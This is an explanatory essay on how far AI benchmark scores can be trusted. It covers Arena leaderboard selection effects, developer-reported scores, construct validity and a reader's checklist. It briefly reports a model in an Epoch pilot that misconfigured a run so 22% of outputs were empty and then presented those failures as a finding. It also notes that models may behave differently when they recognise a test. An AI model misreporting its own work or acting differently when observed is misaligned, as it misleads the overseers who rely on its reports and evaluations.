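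The part due to luck is easier to calculate. If N variants are equally good and their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest rating will on average exceed their true rating by a number of standard errors that depends only on N. The top model on the leaderboard above has a rating of 1550 ± 13 after 3,309 votes. If that is a 95% range, its standard error is about 6.6 points.

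| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected excess, in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 15 |

The Arena's own simulation gives a similar estimate, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The Arena calls this minimal. The effect on votes is small, since a model with a 13-point lead wins only 52% of the time, but 13 extra points would lift the ninth model on the same leaderboard to fourth.

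The excess score that a chosen variant gets from luck also shrinks after release. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that the Arena published with its reply, points out that new votes keep arriving and are not biased towards that variant. If the old votes stay in the calculation, an excess of 13 points falls to 6.5 once the number of votes has doubled and to 1.3 once it has grown tenfold. The excess is therefore largest at launch, when a new model gets the most attention.

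Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by entering the same model twice under different names. Its two ratings were 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The Arena replied that the error ranges overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. The Arena is right, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but Singh and colleagues are also right, because a developer that could publish the higher rating and withdraw the other would benefit from that noise.

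Real variants differ in quality as well as luck, so choosing the one with the highest rating is partly legitimate. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured rating has a standard error of 6.6. The best measured rating will be about 42 points above the average variant's true rating, with around 38 of those points due to real improvement and 4 due to luck. According to the technical note, one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model, and in this example users would get a model that voters like better.

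The researchers' second experiment was closer to this situation. They entered two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of the difference is probably real.

But a model that really improves on the Arena may have become better at pleasing Arena voters and little else. If a developer picks the variant with the longest and most cheerful answers, the points it gains will last even as new votes arrive. Comparing companies is also unfair if one enters the best of 27 variants and another enters its only version. The first company could rank higher even if its average variant is worse than the other company's model.

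### The Arena's other objections and its policy now

Some of the remaining objections address how people might misread the paper more than what it found. The Arena rejected the claim that open models account for only 8.8% of its data and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the paper lists fully open-source models (8.9%) and open-weight models (29.7%) separately, and together they account for 38.6%. The Arena also correctly pointed out that the 112% improvement from training on its data was on ArenaHard, which uses a model as the judge, and not on the Arena itself. The paper describes the test accurately, and the experiment shows a risk but doesn't measure how much anyone's Arena rating rose.

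The Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any company can test as many variants as capacity allows. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025. It also said it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The published rules weaken the charge of secrecy, but the Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that everyone may test several variants, and smaller developers could easily have missed that option before then.

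The Arena's defence of selective publication is less convincing. It said its policy stops developers from simply reporting their highest score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison objected that a developer can test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest. The published score is then still the highest score.

The Arena has since changed several of its policies. In July 2025 it began giving more weight to votes on models that visitors see less often, and in September it began labeling scores from anonymous testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem.

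The Arena has not adopted the two changes that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent. Developers may still test variants with no fixed limit, and they receive the results privately. They can withdraw an unreleased model at any point, but testing of a public model can't be stopped once it has begun. The Arena also still gives developers conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. When a new model reaches the top, readers therefore can't tell how many variants its developer tested first.

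### Do developers inflate their scores?

When others can run a benchmark, they can easily check whether developers exaggerate their scores on it. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
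| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The Mistral figure comes from an outside tester that the company endorsed, so seven of the table's scores come from developers.

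The comparison rules out large exaggerations but not small ones. Epoch's standard errors are 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could miss an exaggeration of about 4 to 6 points. Those errors include variation from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same ones, so the comparison is less sensitive than it could be. Six of the seven scores reported by developers are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If neither side had an advantage, a split at least this favourable to the developers would occur about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers tend to report slightly higher scores, which could come from choosing good settings, without any dishonesty.

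Which models are included matters here too. The comparison uses one model per developer, which leaves out the ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPQA Diamond is also a simple exam, so it has few settings to choose from.

Reported scores can differ more on harder tests. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch measured about 10% when the public version came out the following April. The two tests used different sets of problems, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing power, and the released model differed from the one announced, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's score was false. Still, a customer who expected 25% from the released model would have been disappointed.

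Independent scores can also be higher than the developer's own. Cursor scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro with web access, almost 18 points above Anthropic's figure. The test setup is therefore more informative than the identity of the tester.

Developers might also publish only their flattering scores, even if each one is accurate. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by estimating models' abilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that developers optimise for and once from ten that they don't. They found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting. The test was indirect because no benchmark could belong to both groups to link the two sets of estimates. The benchmarks in the second group also tended to be newer and harder.

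### When every number in the table is accurate

OpenAI made several of these choices in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra and disclosed some of them in footnotes. For every model, the table reports the highest score at any effort level, but some models had more attempts than others. ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six effort levels with OpenAI's memory settings, and Claude Opus 5 at one effort level.

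With those memory settings, the extra attempts added little to the best score. Astra's six scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%, so taking the best added 1.6 points. On the standard scaffold, the six scores averaged 44.7% and the best was 62.7%, a difference of 18 points. Most of that difference is a real effect of effort, which a customer can buy, but a rival tested at only one effort level might have improved by a similar amount at another.

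The mismatched scaffolds favoured OpenAI far more, and the extra instructions for Astra on FrontierCode may have helped too. But the Claude Mythos score in the Fable 5.1 column probably overstated the performance of the Anthropic product most customers could use.

Choosing different benchmarks could have reversed the overall impression. Based on the two models' results on Epoch's field indexes, a table of mostly math tests would probably show a clear win for Astra, and a table of programming tests would probably show a win for Fable 5.1, even if every number in both tables were correct.

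Missing benchmarks are harder to interpret than missing competitors. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores for MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models do best. The likely reason is that both tests are saturated, and the frontier models would probably score very well on them. But according to the study, developers may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or to present a model in a particular way. A missing score is therefore not evidence that a model would do either well or badly on the test.

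Outsiders can reduce the problem by choosing the benchmarks themselves. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the tables from five developers' release reports and kept only the benchmarks that at least two developers had used. This excludes a benchmark that one company picked because its model happened to win, but not one that several companies like because they have all prepared their models for it.

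### Who pays for the benchmark

The organisation that runs a benchmark may depend on the companies it ranks. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that make up most of FrontierMath, and Epoch, which runs the benchmark, did not disclose this until December 2024, around the time of the o3 announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI has access to most of the problems and their solutions, but Epoch withholds the solutions to a separate set so that it can check whether OpenAI's models have an unfair advantage. Epoch has said that OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the material.

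Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, access to the problems lets it do what competitors without access can't: test as many variants and settings as it likes in private and release the combination that scores best, just as Meta could on the Arena. This is a reason to give more weight to results on the withheld problems, and to Epoch's own runs, than to OpenAI's figures for the full set. It doesn't justify dismissing FrontierMath, which Epoch corrected on its own initiative after finding that many of its answers were wrong.

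The Arena depends on developers too. According to its *FAQ*, it earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and to the labs whose models it ranks. It also runs Max, a service that draws on more than 5 million votes to choose a model for each request. Strict limits on private testing would inconvenience the Arena's customers, but they would also get little value from a leaderboard that people no longer trusted.

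Some companies rank their own products, as Cursor does with Composer on CursorBench. Such a company can gain an advantage without falsifying anything by choosing tasks that resemble its customers' work, which are also the tasks it trained its model for. Cursor's audit of SWE-bench deserves more trust than a favourable CursorBench result would, because the audit went against Cursor's own model.

Outsiders can check such results if they have the items, the settings and the responses. The Arena releases part of its voting data and the code for its ratings, so anyone can recalculate a published rating from those votes. But it leaves out the private tests, so outsiders cannot work out how many attempts came before that rating. If a developer stated that number, readers could estimate how much the rating rose by chance because the developer chose the highest-rated variant. The gain would be about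 10 points for ten equally good variants with some 3,300 votes each, and zero for a single attempt.

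## Whether a test measures the ability it is named after

A benchmark can have a correct answer key, plenty of items and no leaked answers, and still measure something other than the ability in its name. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers of three of the projects in the benchmark would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that passed its tests. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

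### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. It is separate from construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that shows the same number every morning is reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of fitness.

How much evidence a high score provides depends on how easily a model could get it without the ability:

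odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of a high score with the ability / chance of a high score without it)

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model is good at legal research, and 95% of models that are good at it pass a certain law exam. If only 5% of the other models pass, a pass raises that probability to 95%. If 40% of the other models pass because they have memorized textbook answers, a pass raises it to only about 70%. Repeating the exam doesn't help, because models that have memorized the answers will pass every time.

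### Four ways to check validity

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover all the important parts of an ability. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, from the work of people in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. The AIME, a US high school math competition, has a gap in coverage that is easy to miss. It doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark made only of AIME problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

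Predictive validity is how well scores predict performance elsewhere, such as at work. The ECI did not predict how Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would compare on tasks from Epoch's own work. The two models tied on the index in November, but Hong found that Fable averaged 82% on those tasks and Astra 65%.

Convergent validity is the degree to which a test agrees with other tests of the same ability. GDPx and Epoch's work tasks both involve skilled professional work, but Astra leads on GDPx and Fable leads on Epoch's tasks, so the two tests can't both be precise measures of one general ability to do such work. The results agree more about software engineering. Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at it, even though Astra leads their benchmark overall, and Astra's predecessor scored lower than Fable's predecessor on Epoch's software index.

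A test has discriminant validity to the degree that its scores aren't affected by things it isn't supposed to measure. Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark tests how well models handle long, complex tasks by having them play the strategy video game Slay the Spire. The game is almost ten years old, so a model might win by remembering published advice. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch therefore also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original game and 35% in the sequel, so knowledge of the original is unlikely to be the only reason it wins. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the two figures don't show how much that knowledge helps.

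### From a high score to ability at work

People who expect a model with a high score to be useful at work usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The model got a high score.
2. The items represent the ability.
3. A model needs the ability to succeed on the items.
4. Conditions at work resemble conditions in the test.
5. Therefore, the model has the ability at work.

If any premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, although it may still be true.

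Chance, faulty answer keys and leaked answers can undermine the premise that the model earned its score. But this premise is the easiest to check, because others can rerun the test, as Epoch did with GPQA Diamond, and audit the key. The other premises concern how the test relates to something outside it, so rerunning the test can't settle them.

### Whether the items represent the ability

It is hard to judge whether a test's items represent an ability if nobody has defined the ability. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing.

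| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Of all the benchmarks, only about 41% had a widely accepted definition. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the makers took every item from datasets that were easy to get, which gives little reason to think the items are representative.

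These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.52, which on a yes-or-no question would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. GDPval, GDPx and Epoch's work tasks came later, so realistic tasks are probably more common in today's comparisons of frontier models than in the review.

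A test is easier to defend as a measure of a narrow ability than of a broad one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade school math, but they are concerned about people treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. A modest number of items can represent a large range of work if the benchmark's makers first define that range and then sample from it at random or by category. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling.

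### Whether success requires the ability

Most benchmark questions require several abilities. A GSM8K problem requires reading comprehension, reasoning and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in any of them. GSM8K's makers gave their model a calculator to reduce the role of arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest reducing it in the benchmark itself, for example by accepting an unevaluated expression such as 12 × 7 as the answer.

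A test has a more serious problem if a model can pass it without the ability it is named after. Epoch AI argues that the setup of SWE-bench Verified looks realistic because the model starts with what a maintainer would see. The hidden tests check that the bug is gone and the rest of the program still works, but a real maintainer also reads the code before accepting it.

To measure how much difference this makes, METR hired four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 265 fixes that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. They also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and METR did not tell them which were which.

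The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so even good work often fails a second review. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would accept its fix on 24.5%. Its adjusted rate is 24.5% / 0.68 = 36%, which is 24 percentage points below its benchmark score. The average gap for the five models was also 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

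Some of the rejected fixes had passed the tests even though they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so a model can pass without fixing the bug. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's coding standards, which shows only that fixing a bug and writing code a project will keep are different abilities. GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality than the Claude models, so the tests can also make two models look closer than a maintainer would judge them to be.

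Some limits of the study may exaggerate the gap. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a fix after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found many tests in this benchmark that reject correct work, but the maintainers in METR's study accepted fixes that had failed the tests on only one of the 27 tasks they checked. Correcting for this barely changed the results. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

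### Whether work resembles the test

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, yet AI's economic effects were still muted. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes this gap partly to the need to grade benchmarks quickly, which favours tidy tasks with clear endpoints. Muted economic effects are weak evidence against GDPval, because businesses can take years to adopt even a tool that works well. But the essay also describes a direct test, in which Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI agents.

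- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model:** Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original.
- **Writing a newsletter article from supplied data:** Claude Opus 4.5 got about 40 comments over two rounds, and Ho would still rather have started again.
- **Moving a finished article from Google Docs to a publishing site:** ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

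Ho chose tasks he expected to be difficult for AI and spent at most an hour on each, so these failures are compatible with GPT-5.2's high GDPval score. But they show that a model can match experts on many professional tasks and still fail at a chore that takes a person two hours.

Epoch then turned the idea into a regular evaluation, the Epoch Automation Reports. The October round had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help. Staff graded the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could automate the task.

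The top average of 65% doesn't mean the best models could do 65% of the work. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes. The models also tended to meet the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A model can't make this mistake on a benchmark that supplies a finished experiment and asks for an analysis. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart.

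Hong reports that in November the models again fell short of the standard for employees, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a model checking its own output may miss these faults.

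OpenAI's flagship averaged 65% in both rounds, while Anthropic's rose from 65% to 82%. Both companies' flagships had improved on the ECI between rounds. If the tasks in the two rounds were comparable, a higher ECI score came with better work only for Anthropic's flagship.

Fable's 17-point lead is large, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap is about 7.5 points. The lead would then be a little over two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that Fable is better at Epoch's kind of work, but much weaker evidence that it is better at nursing, sales or bookkeeping.

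Epoch's rules may also make the models look worse than they would be in practice, where a new employee would normally get comments on a first draft. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. A score based only on tasks that AI can't yet do will understate how much of the work it can do. If the chart task had counted equally with the other 11 and earned full marks, the October average would have been about 68%.

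Benchmark makers can also make test conditions more like those of real work. In AA-Briefcase, models have to find what they need in thousands of files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half of the criteria. A test can therefore combine realistic conditions with automated grading, although creating the files takes work.

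A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent breaks rules to finish a task, because a model that behaves well during the test may not do so in real use. It matters less for tests of skill, since knowing that a math problem comes from a test doesn't by itself help a model solve it.

### Equal scores and different mistakes

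Even if a test measures the right ability, two models with the same score may not be interchangeable. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Pairs of models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. For models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. The results on GPQA were similar.

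Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. If two models each score 70% and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the questions, and they will give different wrong answers to some of the others. A disagreement rate below 38% therefore suggests that strong models share many of their mistakes. On a saturated test, models can't disagree much, since two models that each score 95% can differ on at most 10% of the questions.

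More importantly, Yang and Wang argue that the effect of mistakes depends on where they occur. They simulated a study of 10,000 patients in which a new antibiotic raises the risk of an adverse reaction, with a true effect of 1.0 on a statistical scale. In the simulation, three AI annotators read the patients' records and marked who had a reaction.

| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug |
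|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more reactions in patients who took the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more reactions in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the drug's true risk. The other two had nearly the same accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

They then used eight real models to repeat the text analysis in two published studies. The first study tested a reading program on 5,494 schoolchildren. Human graders' scores on the children's social studies essays gave an effect of 0.44. When the models graded the essays, all eight estimates indicated that the program helped, but they ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, a difference of 84%. The model whose grades correlated best with the human graders' did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

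The second study found that Russian state television was more likely to link the country's officials to good economic news than to bad. Two of the eight models reversed this finding. Switching models can therefore change a researcher's conclusion as well as its precision. Yang and Wang recommend repeating important analyses with several strong models.

These two reanalyses are weaker evidence about models with equal scores. The eight models ranged from the small Olmo-3-7B to gpt-oss-120B, so some of the variation probably comes from differences in overall ability. All eight were open-weight models, and the best closed models might agree more.

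### Benchmarks as a guide to broad progress

A benchmark can be a poor measure of what a model will do at work and still show whether models are improving. METR says its results don't mean that benchmarks are uninformative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark, and maintainers also accepted many more of its fixes. METR estimates that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Counting only models that led the field at release, the estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. We therefore don't know whether the gap is growing.

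The strongest evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often people judge a model's work on 240 real freelance projects to be at least as good as the professional's. Among earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at about 4%. The Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that three newer models did better. Those three rank in the same order on SWE-bench Pro.

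| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 15.8% |

Three models would fall in the same order by luck one time in six, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index is only about five projects. Fable 5's lead is more convincing, and it is notable because SWE-bench Pro tests programming, while the freelance projects involve multimedia work that takes people several days. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* suggests that the first round of testing probably didn't bring out the models' full abilities, so part of the rise since the earlier models may come from better testing.

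The benchmarks in the table rank the models in the same order but give very different scores. A buyer could reasonably have used SWE-bench Pro to guess that Fable 5 would be the best of the three at freelance projects, but not that it would match a professional on about one project in six. Epoch AI also expects progress on work benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but argues that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs. The tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so someone still has to decide what needs doing, assign the work and judge the result.

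## How a non-specialist can judge a benchmark score

Eight questions are enough to judge most benchmark scores, and five of them need no technical knowledge. A reader can usually answer them from the benchmark's website, the footnotes to a score table and a web search. It is best to ask them in this order, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

| Question | Where to look | Good answer | Bad answer | Technical knowledge |
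|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What do the items ask? | Sample items on the benchmark's website | They resemble the work the reader cares about | They resemble it only in name | None |
| 2. Who ran the test, and did they run all the models alike? | Footnotes to the score table | One tester used the same scaffold, tools and effort setting for every model | The setups differ, or the footnotes don't mention them | Some |
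| 3. Is the gap larger than the error range? | Error bars, or the number of items | The gap is clearly larger | The gap is smaller, or nobody gives the number of items | Simple arithmetic |
| 4. Is there room above the leaders? | The top of the leaderboard | The leaders are spread out in the middle of the scale | They all score about 97%, or about 3% | None |
| 5. Has anyone audited the answer key? | A web search for the benchmark's name and "audit" or "errors" | Outsiders found few faults, or the makers fixed them | An audit found many faults, and they remain | None |
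| 6. Could the model know the answers or look them up? | The benchmark's description, and footnotes about tools | The items are new or private | The answers are online and the model could search the web | Some |
| 7. What did the publisher leave out? | Rivals' tables and the developer's previous table | The developer reports the same benchmarks each time, even when it loses | Benchmarks or rivals have disappeared without explanation | None |
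| 8. Does another kind of test agree? | A different type of benchmark from another organisation | It puts the models in the same order | It reverses them | None |

### How much each answer should count

The first question matters most, because a score on the wrong kind of task is irrelevant however careful the measurement. In the Epoch AI podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, suggests concluding only that a model that does well on a benchmark can do tasks like the ones in it, and requiring more evidence for any broader claim. By this rule, a high score on GPQA Diamond means that a model can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, which is only a small part of a scientist's job.

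A large gap between two models' scores can come from differences in how they were tested. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent, can change a score by up to 15%, so a gap of that size between scores from different scaffolds doesn't show which model is better. Whether the developer or an outsider ran the test matters less, since Epoch found no significant exaggeration when it checked developers' GPQA scores.

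To check whether chance could explain the gap between two models with similar scores on the same items, a reader can divide 100 by the square root of the number of items. The result is roughly the smallest gap, in percentage points, that chance would rarely produce, and a reader should treat a smaller gap as a tie. This threshold is 10 points for 100 items, 5 for 400 and 2 for 2,500. It allows for about two standard errors, each of at most 50/√n points, where n is the number of items.

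The answer to the fourth question mainly shows whether the ranking of the top models is worth considering. If it isn't, the choice between them should depend on something else, such as price.

Faulty answer keys and leaked answers should make a reader doubt the exact score and any small lead, but they rarely explain a large one. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the items. The second score is the most useful for a non-specialist. If the models rank in the same order on the cleaner subset, the faults probably don't matter for choosing between them.

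An omitted benchmark deserves only moderate suspicion, because a developer can have innocent reasons for leaving it out. But a table in which one model scores highest in every row is weak evidence if that model's developer chose the rows.

The best confirmation of a benchmark result is a similar result on different kinds of test. An exam, an agentic benchmark and a set of tasks graded by people have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain why a model leads all three. If the results differ, the test closest to the intended use is the best guide.

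### The questions applied to four benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that the center runs every model in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, so its scores are easier to compare than the scores developers report. The corrected version of FrontierMath has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions.

| Question | SWE-bench Pro | HLE-Diamond | FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 (corrected) | The Arena |
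|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Items | 731 public programming tasks in four languages | 1,000 hard academic questions | 338 extremely hard math problems | Whatever visitors ask |
| 2. Run alike? | Yes in the Center for AI Safety's results, not always between developers' | Yes in Artificial Analysis' results, without tools | Yes if Epoch ran all the models | Yes, but developers choose which variant to enter |
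| 3. Gap needed | About 4 points | About 3 points | About 5 points overall, 15 on Tier 4 | Depends on the number of votes; see the rank spread |
| 4. Room at the top? | Little, because many tasks are broken | Yes, the leader had 68% in October | Almost none on Tier 4 | No ceiling, since ratings are relative |
| 5. Audit? | Yes, about 30% of tasks are broken | The makers refined an exam that had many errors | Yes, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the original problems | No answer key |
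| 6. Known answers? | Yes, the original fixes are online | Possibly, since the questions are public | Unlikely for most developers, but OpenAI has most of the solutions | No fixed answers, but developers can train on similar requests |
| 7. Left out? | How many passes used a fix found online | Results with tools | Most of the problems, so outsiders can't check them | How many variants a developer tried |
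| 8. Other tests? | The Remote Labor Index agrees on three models, but DeepSWE reverses two of them | The leader also shared first place on the ECI | GPT-6 Astra also leads on CritPt, a physics benchmark | Tests of accuracy can disagree |
| Reasonable use | Spotting large differences in programming | Comparing academic knowledge and reasoning | Comparing models that are not yet near the ceiling | Finding out which answers people like |

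HLE-Diamond does best in the table, but its total combines reasoning and knowledge scores, which a buyer may want to compare separately. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% overall and GPT-6 Astra 64%, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning questions, so the whole lead comes from the knowledge questions, where Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. Someone who needs a model to reason about documents they supply should therefore treat the two as tied.

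On SWE-bench Pro, differences in setup matter more than chance. Claude Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 80.3% to 69.2%, which is three times the gap needed to rule out chance. But Cursor measured Opus 4.8 at 87.1% when the agent could search the web, so changing the setup moved its score by more than the gap between the two models. The 11-point lead is good evidence only if both models ran under the same conditions.

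### Reading one claim

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam. The claims that reach the news are typically like this one, with a developer reporting a single score for its own model on a well-known test.

The score is evidence of how well the model answers very hard exam questions, not of how well it does research, which requires first finding a question worth answering. If Anthropic used the full set of 2,500 questions, the margin of error is less than 2 points either way, so chance is not a concern.

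"With tools" may mean that the model could search the web. The exam has been public since early 2025, so a search may now find a page that includes both a question and its answer, although Epoch AI notes that the questions are meant to resist quick answers from a web search. A reader should check which tools the model had and whether Anthropic blocked such pages. Without that information, the reader can't tell how much of the score reflects knowledge, skilled research or looking up the answers.

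The highest achievable score on the exam is probably well below 100%. HLE-Verified repaired 1,143 of the questions, and GPT-5.2's score on them rose by 38 points. This suggests that the original exam marks correct answers wrong on at least about 435 questions, so a model that answered everything correctly would score at most about 83%. By this rough estimate, Fable is within about 9 points of the highest achievable score, rather than 26.

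People often compare such scores with the first results on the exam. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. The exam's makers had removed questions that leading models could answer, so models of that generation were bound to start near zero. This filter and the use of tools explain some of the later rise, but 66 points is far too much to explain without real progress.

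The 74.2% also can't be compared with Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond, because the questions differ and Opus 5.5 had no tools. A careful version of the claim is that, according to its developer, Fable 5.2 with tools matched the listed answer on about three quarters of a public set of very hard academic questions.

### Benchmark reviews and checklists

Few readers have time to audit a benchmark themselves, but they can check whether Epoch AI has audited it. Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews in October 2026 to provide consistent information about benchmark quality, according to Stewart in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. It labels each benchmark "verified", "flawed" or "not enough information". In the batch that Mantell and Stewart announced on 23 October, Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information about four others.

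Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are. But Epoch's staff evaluate models professionally, and even they could not reach a verdict on half of the eight. So a reader who can't find out how a benchmark works should not assume that their own lack of expertise is the reason.

A "flawed" label is a reason to open the review, because flaws can make scores too high, too low or less precise. Epoch has a conflict of interest, because it also makes benchmarks that compete with the ones it reviews. Its record of correcting FrontierMath, one of its own benchmarks, is somewhat reassuring.

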